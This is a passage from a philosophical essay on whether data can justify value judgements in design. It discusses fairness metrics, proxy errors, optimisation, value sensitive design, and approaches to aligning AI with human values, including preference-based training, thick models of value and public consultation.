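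Fairness may also require something that none of these rates measures. Van de Poel objects that the rates have no clear connection to philosophical ideas of justice and that they ignore procedural justice, which concerns how people reach a decision. Kathryn might reasonably want to see why her score was high and have somebody remove the pet medicine from her record, even if the program's error rates were the same for every group.

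### Cost and need

The calculation for the two towns assumed that the researchers knew who would misuse opioids. Real programs learn from whatever records exist, and these may not contain what the designers care about. Laufer and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program used, by their account, on 200 million Americans a year to help distribute health services. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' future health costs, but their health needs were what mattered. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the program systematically recommended fewer of them for medical resources.

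Suppose two equally ill women each need care worth $10,000 next year. One will receive all of it. The other lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she will receive only $6,000 worth. A program that predicts both costs perfectly and offers extra help to anyone above $8,000 will help only the first woman, who would have received all the care she needed anyway. Its developers would find no errors if they compared its predictions with the hospital's accounts.

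Social scientists call a measure valid if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Laufer and colleagues distinguish conceptual errors, such as using a proxy in place of the real quantity, from measurement errors, in which instruments or methods don't work as expected. A faulty thermometer produces a measurement error. Using cost as a proxy for need is a conceptual error, so better accounting wouldn't correct it.

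The developers could check their proxy, cost, against other evidence of need, such as blood tests or the number of illnesses a patient has. If people who are sicker by these measures often cost less, cost is a poor measure of need. But this check depends on a rough idea of what need is. Need might mean how ill someone is, or how much their health would improve with extra care. A dying man may be much more ill than a woman with early diabetes but benefit much less from the programme. Even if the developers measured both illness and benefit accurately, they would still have to decide which patient needs the place more.

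Random errors can also matter when someone uses measurements to search for the best option. Laufer and colleagues describe a mathematical method for choosing investments, developed by Harry Markowitz, that did worse in practice than dividing the money equally. The method put too much money into the assets whose returns had the largest estimation errors. Similarly, if the ferry operator tested fifty identical engines on an imprecise bench and bought the one with the highest reading, his choice would mostly reflect measurement error. This resembles Goodhart's law, except that the measure can become unreliable without anyone changing their behaviour.

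### Calling a decision "optimal"

Optimisation means finding the option that does best by some objective while meeting certain constraints. Laufer and colleagues go through the process stage by stage to show where people make value choices that the word "optimal" tends to hide. The ferry operator has to make some at every stage:

| Stage | A choice for the ferry operator |
|---|---|
| Objective | Should he minimise fuel per crossing or fuel per passenger? |
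| Options | Should he compare only new engines, or also consider a slower timetable? |
| Constraints | How much noise may the ferry make near houses? |
| Measurement | Should he rely on the test bench or measure fuel use in rough seas? |
| Use | Is the result for one ferry, or will he apply it to the whole fleet? |

People's objectives are rarely as simple as the ones they announce. Carmakers advertise that they want to build the safest possible cars, but Laufer and colleagues point out that the safest car is one that stays parked. Carmakers actually want cars that are safe enough while also being fast, comfortable and profitable, so somebody has to decide how much safety is enough.

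The list of options is easier to overlook. If the operator compares only engines A and B, the results won't show whether running the ferry more slowly would save more fuel than either. His list also reflects what he thinks is his to decide. He may never have considered asking the island's residents whether they need a late-night crossing.

A team can also leave out a value altogether. According to van de Poel, a Dutch judge banned the voting computers then in use in 2007 because they didn't guarantee a secret ballot and nobody could independently check the count. Testing how quickly and accurately they added up votes wouldn't have revealed either problem.

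Using a result repeatedly can change its effect. Laufer and colleagues discuss software that used historical crime data to send police patrols to neighbourhoods where police had recorded crime before. Officers could then record more crime there, which would lead the software to send them back. Each decision might look sensible by itself, but over several years the records came to reflect where police had patrolled.

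Laufer and colleagues conclude that calling a decision optimal doesn't justify it. Swapping "maximise" for "minimise" turns the worst option into the optimal one. People can also choose a decision first and then find an objective that makes it optimal, because any decision is the solution to *some* optimisation problem. If the ferry operator wanted to buy engine B because his brother-in-law sold it, he could announce that his goal was to get as much work and usable heat as possible from each litre of fuel, and then truthfully report that engine B was optimal.

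### The defence from professional standards

Engineers can reasonably reply to much of this that they seldom invent their own targets. They follow building codes, safety standards and emission limits that other people have argued about, applied and revised for decades, often after accidents. An engineer who makes a handrail as high as the code requires is relying on a well-tested public judgement, not imposing her personal values on people who use the stairs. That judgement is probably better than any she could quickly make alone.

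The profession also acknowledges that engineering involves values. Under ABET's definition of engineering, which Brey also quotes, engineers work "for the benefit of mankind". Van de Poel accepts that an authoritative list of values might reflect a "legitimate societal consensus", and suggests that legal requirements could provide some of the thresholds for what is good enough.

This is a strong reason for engineers to follow standards, and it explains why they can usually work without debating ethics. But the justification for their targets then comes from earlier value judgements and the process that produced them. A test can show that an engine's exhaust meets the legal limit, but showing that the limit is right requires defending how lawmakers balanced the health of people near the harbour against the price of a ferry ticket. Van de Poel says that taking values from an authority risks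 the naturalistic fallacy, though his worry seems closer to Hume's.

Standards also reflect the dangers that people knew about when they wrote them. Household refrigerators long used a coolant called CFC 12, which doesn't burn and isn't very poisonous, so it did well on the usual safety and health tests. Then scientists discovered that such chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments banned them in the 1990s. Engineers looking for a replacement found that coolants with more hydrogen atoms break down sooner in the atmosphere but also catch fire more easily. They could measure both properties for every candidate, but they couldn't determine from the measurements how much risk of a kitchen fire to accept to protect the atmosphere. The people who wrote the old safety standards had never had to decide that.

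A new material can also make a standard unsuitable, even when the value behind it stays the same. Van de Poel mentions that safety requires quite different things of a ship made from plastics and composites than of a steel ship. An engineer who applied the steel standard to a plastic hull would follow the profession's rules without serving their purpose.

It also matters who took part in setting a standard. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful groups and neglect those of marginalised people and future generations. Suppose ferry companies and a port authority agree on a noise limit without consulting shore residents. Engineers could design to that limit for thirty years without a complaint from either party, even if the noise kept those residents from sleeping well.

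## Where can the value judgement come from, and what can data still do?

The ferry companies and the port authority were able to agree on a bad noise limit because nobody asked the people who lived on the shore. Value sensitive design, which researchers have developed since the 1990s, is partly a method for preventing such omissions. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In a computerised medical records system, doctors and insurers are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. Designers have often given too little attention to patients' privacy.

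Designers using the method identify both groups, work out how the technology could help or harm each, and name the values at stake. This gives them somewhere to look for the value judgement that click data and bench tests can't supply.

### Cookies, consent and city planning

Friedman and colleagues divide the work into three kinds of investigation and move back and forth between them. In conceptual investigations, they work out what a value means and how to weigh it against others. In empirical investigations, they study people through interviews, experiments or records of behaviour. In technical investigations, they examine the technology itself to see which values it supports or hinders.

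One of their examples is about cookies, small files that websites store on people's computers and can use to track them. The researchers first worked out what informed consent to a cookie would require. The user should hear about the likely benefits and harms, understand them, be capable of deciding, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to refuse.

They then judged two popular browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, by these five criteria. The browsers had improved between 1995 and 1999, but a newly installed one still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The researchers redesigned an open-source browser to meet the criteria better, and their trials of it led them to add a sixth, minimal distraction. If a browser keeps asking people for consent, they may stop reading the questions and give the same answer every time.

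The trials changed the researchers' view of what consent requires, but only because they already thought that cookies should require consent. A company that wanted people to accept as many cookies as possible might have welcomed the same finding.

Another project, the UrbanSim software, forecasts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its designers committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. They treated other values, such as affordable housing and short commutes, as matters for residents to disagree about, and let people choose which forecasts to look at. This affected what the software had to measure. Some residents cared about being able to walk around their neighbourhood, and modelling walking takes a more detailed map than modelling cars. A coarser model might have forecast traffic accurately but been no use to those residents.

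### The dispute over stakeholders' values

Friedman and colleagues accept that facts don't logically entail values. But they define a value as whatever people "consider important in life", which includes morning tea as well as friendship and clean air. Based on psychological and anthropological research, they also hold that some values are universal, a claim they call empirical, not philosophical. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms but still have conventions that give people some privacy.

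The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2010 that value sensitive design can't distinguish genuine moral values from people's "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". If designers take what stakeholders value as their normative starting point, she argued, they risk confusing facts with values. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) apply the objection to universal values. Even if data show that people everywhere hold a value, it doesn't follow that they should hold it, just as the approval of whole societies didn't make slavery right.

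The objection succeeds against anyone who justifies a design by pointing out that its values are universal. It has less force against UrbanSim, whose designers chose fairness themselves rather than surveying residents to find out whether to be fair. But they give little argument for choosing those three values over others, such as prosperity. Alan Borning, who worked on UrbanSim, later argued with Michael Muller that people who use the method often write as if they had no viewpoint of their own, and so claim more authority and impartiality than they have.

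The method's founders have since become more cautious. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes that Friedman and a later co-author, Hendry, decline to give "a definitive answer" about universal values. They also decline to adopt a particular ethical theory, because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement".

### Principles between theories and cases

Jacobs and Huldtgren think that designers need an ethical theory, but doubt that the most general theories will help. An engineer can't tell from the principle that we should produce the most happiness whether an office calendar should show everyone the details of a colleague's appointments. Designers who compare a new case with settled ones still need a principle to decide which similarities matter.

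They therefore recommend mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy. Each principle creates a duty that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. Designers make the principle specific by stating who should do what, to whom, when and how. In medicine, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress use four such principles: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just.

People who disagree about ethical theory can often agree on these principles. A utilitarian may support autonomy because people are usually happier running their own lives, while a follower of Kant may support it because she thinks it is wrong to use people as tools. This agreement helps a design team, which has to make joint decisions and may not include a philosopher.

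Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the objection that people rank, specify and balance such principles very differently. Suppose two engineers at the video app both accept that they should respect autonomy. One concludes that autoplay can stay on if there is a visible switch, and the other that it should stay off until a viewer turns it on. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* quotes a similar point from van de Poel, who says that turning values into design requirements "is hardly deductive", since "more than one specification is possible".

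They mainly answer that mid-level principles give better guidance than the alternatives, which may be true but doesn't settle the engineers' disagreement. They would also let designers choose their own ethical theory, so the two engineers could start from different principles too.

A theory made for a particular field faces the same difficulty. Van Wynsberghe's method for designing healthcare robots relies on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* observes that such a method seems to assume that these four elements and enough detail about the context would resolve any conflict. But suppose that a robot lifts patients more safely than a nurse can, while giving her fewer chances to notice that someone is frightened. Using the robot would be better for competence but worse for attentiveness, and the designer couldn't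 determine which matters more even by knowing everything about the ward.

Principles can still improve the argument. An engineer who appeals to autonomy to justify leaving autoplay on has to explain how a setting that few people change respects their choices. He wouldn't have to explain this if he cited only session length.

### Van de Poel's five sources

Van de Poel considers five places where designers might find the values they need, and thinks that none is enough by itself.

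Designers' values will affect a product, so designers should be aware of them. But designers have biases and blind spots, and it would be unjust to consider only their values when a product affects many other people. Consulting stakeholders corrects some of this, but stakeholders may disagree or overlook something important. Some things they value also have no moral weight, and *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives morning tea as an example.

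Moral theory could help designers sort through what stakeholders tell them, but moral theories conflict and none is generally accepted as right. Official lists of ethical principles, such as one from a European Union expert group on AI, tend to be too general. A list may require fairness without defining it for software that flags patients as likely to misuse opioids.

The remaining option is to have an AI system learn values from people. Somebody would have to build in a way to identify which of those values are morally relevant. Van de Poel adds that a system able to learn new values may also unlearn good ones.

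He suggests combining the five sources. This should help, because each can correct mistakes in the others. Shore residents know about noise that the ferry's engineers never hear, and a law may protect a minority whom most residents dislike. But when the sources disagree, designers still have to decide which to follow.

Van de Poel hopes people can agree about what counts as a proper argument, though he doesn't expect them to agree about values. He proposes that a property of something is a value if it corresponds to a reason to respond favourably to that thing, even if other reasons outweigh it. Safety is a value of a car in this sense, but being red probably isn't.

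Long sessions on a video app are a harder case, because an advertiser may see a reason to welcome them and a parent may not. The test doesn't settle who is right, but under it the advertiser has to give a reason, which might be that viewers enjoy long sessions or that the sessions pay for free videos. Other people can then examine that reason.

### What a good assistant would do

AI developers often treat people's preferences as the target of a system's training. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this is a mistake, because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore better understood as evidence of these than as something basic. A shopper's grocery choices may show how she trades price against quality, but not how she would trade her career against her family. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues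 accept that satisfying preferences can be a reasonable aim in narrow tasks like shopping or planning a trip.

They also argue that developers misdescribe their own methods. When a company pays people to compare a chatbot's answers, it usually asks which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they personally prefer. A rater who enjoys rude jokes may still mark a rude answer as harmful. Her ratings help the system learn a standard that the company chose when it wrote the question.

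Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose designing each system to meet standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They think this includes admitting uncertainty about what users want, helping them make hard choices without pretending to know the answer, letting their values change without manipulating them, and refusing to help them harm others.

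However, meeting the standards of a role doesn't show that those standards are justified. A machine that excelled at keeping casino guests gambling would meet the standards of a good casino host. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also require everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Under that requirement, a casino would have to satisfy gamblers' families as well as its owners.

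They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it. Adding up their answers would show how much pleasure the chatbot could give them, but not whether a company should offer it, because the copyright owners might reasonably claim a veto.

People disagree about what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the view that everyone must do better than they would from a fair starting position, and the more demanding view that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. To apply either view, we need to know which starting positions are fair or which objections are reasonable, and people who disagree about a technology are likely to disagree about this too.

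People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could sometimes use the standards people *would* agree to, or let each group run its own system if this does little harm to others. They admit the danger is greater when one group's system can seriously harm another, but hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also think people will agree more easily on norms than on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other. That seems plausible, since neighbours can agree on quiet hours without agreeing on how much a good night's sleep is worth.

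### Thick models of value

A related research programme tries to improve how machines represent values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) complain in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommender system, "daily active users" in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. Neither a viewing log nor a ranking of preferences can show whether someone scrolls for her friends' company or because she can't stop.

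They argue that writing principles in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem either. One public exercise produced the principle "The AI should be fun", which gives a chatbot little guidance on how to answer a question about a tax bill.

They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

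- A value must have the right subject or form. For example, it may have to be part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth as a mere means to other things.
- It must have a connection to real situations or practices, such as a rule that a community actually accepts.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness. Honesty, for instance, tends to remain useful for different people in different situations.
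- It must improve on another value. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the person you are talking to may explain when each should come first.

Moral graph elicitation is an interview method in which people tell a language model how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. They also explain what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. The method doesn't record their answers as votes for or against abortion. The aim is to find out what guides people's choices without collecting political slogans.

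Edelman and colleagues say that they restrict only the form of values, as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. But restricting the form can affect the content. Somebody who answers "pro-life" may be repeating a slogan, or she may sincerely believe that abortion is wrong. If the interviewer turns her answer into "compassion", she may appear in the data to agree with someone who also values compassion but thinks the girl should be free to end the pregnancy, even though the two still disagree about abortion.

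It takes outside judgement to decide which statements express real values, as it does when economists discard some choices as mistakes. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how 94 papers on aligning AI with human values use the word "values". They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what values are, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in, and 91 per cent didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values a system should follow.

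These figures probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from work that cited four influential papers, at least three of which are about training systems with human feedback. The papers were also difficult to judge. Two readers agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time on whether a paper's account of values was "thick", meaning rich in social context, or "thin".

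Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw more on anthropology and psychology, which could help designers notice values that a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't capture. But a richer description of what people value wouldn't show designers which values to promote.

### Asking the public

Some people think a fair procedure can supply the value judgement when nobody can prove which values are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 proposal that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". They find this formula hard to put into practice, but credit him with an argument similar to theirs, that people can reach a fair agreement without all accepting the same account of which outcomes are better.

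Companies have tried to consult the public on a small scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed, and made changes based on some of the disagreements. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports that agreement was 80 per cent, that participants came originally from more than 50 countries, and that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content.

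OpenAI had earlier funded outside teams to test different ways of collecting public views. One team gave people voting tokens to divide among many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. They also had trouble reaching people with poor access to digital technology, which can bias the results.

If people's opinions change from one day to the next, a company has to decide which answers to follow. It could average them, or look for views that people keep after discussing the question. It also decides whom to invite, what to ask and which disagreements require a change. Survey results can inform these decisions, but the company has to make some of them before it can design a survey.

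### Is agreement just another fact about opinion?

If 80 per cent of people surveyed agree with a rule, or even if everyone votes for it, that is evidence of their opinions, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. It aims at both, so it examines whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable instead of taking them as given.

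Agreement can still count in favour of a design in at least two ways, one of which is as evidence. If many people who know different things think carefully about a noise limit and independently reach the same conclusion, they may have noticed something important. This evidence is weaker if they all read the same misleading leaflet.

Agreement can also matter as consent. Suppose five friends vote on where to eat and choose a restaurant with bad food. The vote gives them a reason to go there, even though it doesn't make the food better, because each of them had a say in how they would spend the evening. Similarly, a ferry company that agrees with residents on a last crossing at ten o'clock may have a good reason to keep to it, even if half past nine would have been better for everyone.

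This second argument relies on the value judgement that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It supports an agreement only if nobody used threats or lies to get it and the people it disadvantages took part in making it. OpenAI's survey could be evidence that its rules are reasonable, but the respondents didn't consent on behalf of everyone else who uses ChatGPT.

A procedure can't justify itself either. Before residents can vote on the noise limit, somebody has to decide who counts as a resident. They could vote on that too, but then somebody would have to decide who takes part in the earlier vote. At some point they need a reason to include people that doesn't come from a vote, such as the fact that the noise wakes those people up and the judgement that this matters.

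### What data can do

Once designers have a value judgement, they can use data to test whether a design serves it. In another project that Friedman and colleagues describe, researchers wanted to improve the health and mood of people in offices without windows. They thought a large screen showing a live view of the outdoors might help. They tested this by comparing the same office with a real window, with a screen showing the identical view, and with the window covered.

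In preliminary results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window. But when they looked for 30 seconds or more, the real window helped them recover better from mild stress. Given the aim of making people healthier, the stress measurements showed that the screen was not as good as the window. A designer who counted only how often people looked would have missed this difference.

Data can also reveal side effects. If a council wants a new road to shorten journeys, UrbanSim could forecast how much rural land would become suburbs as a result. Planners have some evidence of how far to trust the model. When researchers gave it 1980 data for the area around Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, its forecast of where jobs would be in 1994 closely matched their actual locations, with a correlation of 0.917 when the researchers allowed for small errors in location. The council would still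 have to decide how much rural land to give up for shorter journeys.

Data can also show whom a design affects, and how. The office screen showed people walking through a public plaza, who didn't know that a camera was filming them. Researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and found that more women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the pictures would appear nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them. The survey identified people whose objections the designers needed to answer, but it couldn't settle whether filming them was wrong, since people can object to something harmless or fail to object to something harmful.

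Data can also refute factual assumptions behind a value claim. In 1999 a website might have argued that its cookies respected people's autonomy because people had agreed to them. The researchers' study of browsers showed that many users couldn't have meaningfully agreed, because their browsers accepted cookies without telling them. The argument therefore fails even if we accept its premise about autonomy. The website could instead argue that tracking pays for free articles, but researchers can check the factual claims behind that argument too.

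Finally, data can help people revise their values. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of comparing our general principles with our judgements about particular cases and adjusting both until they fit together. If a principle we like has a consequence that seems unacceptable, we can change the principle or reconsider our judgement of the consequence.

Suppose engineers are designing a camera system that lets families check on elderly relatives. They start from the principle that a family should know whatever might help keep a relative safe. Friedman and colleagues imagine an interview in which an older person is happy for her family to know that she has visitors, but not who they are, because she may have a new friend and thinks that is none of their business. The engineers, who had thought of her only as someone to protect, may now judge that showing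 her visitors' faces would be wrong. They may revise their principle so that families learn only what they need to know for her safety, and the system might then show only that somebody is with her.

The interview gave them a reason to reconsider, but they could still have kept their principle and decided that her safety mattered more than her privacy, especially if a previous visitor had stolen from her. Her son and her best friend might think equally carefully about the same interview and reach different conclusions. Philosophers have long worried about this feature of reflective equilibrium, because people can also make bad principles consistent with each other. If the son thinks that old people have no right to a private life, he can watch many such interviews without finding anything that contradicts him.
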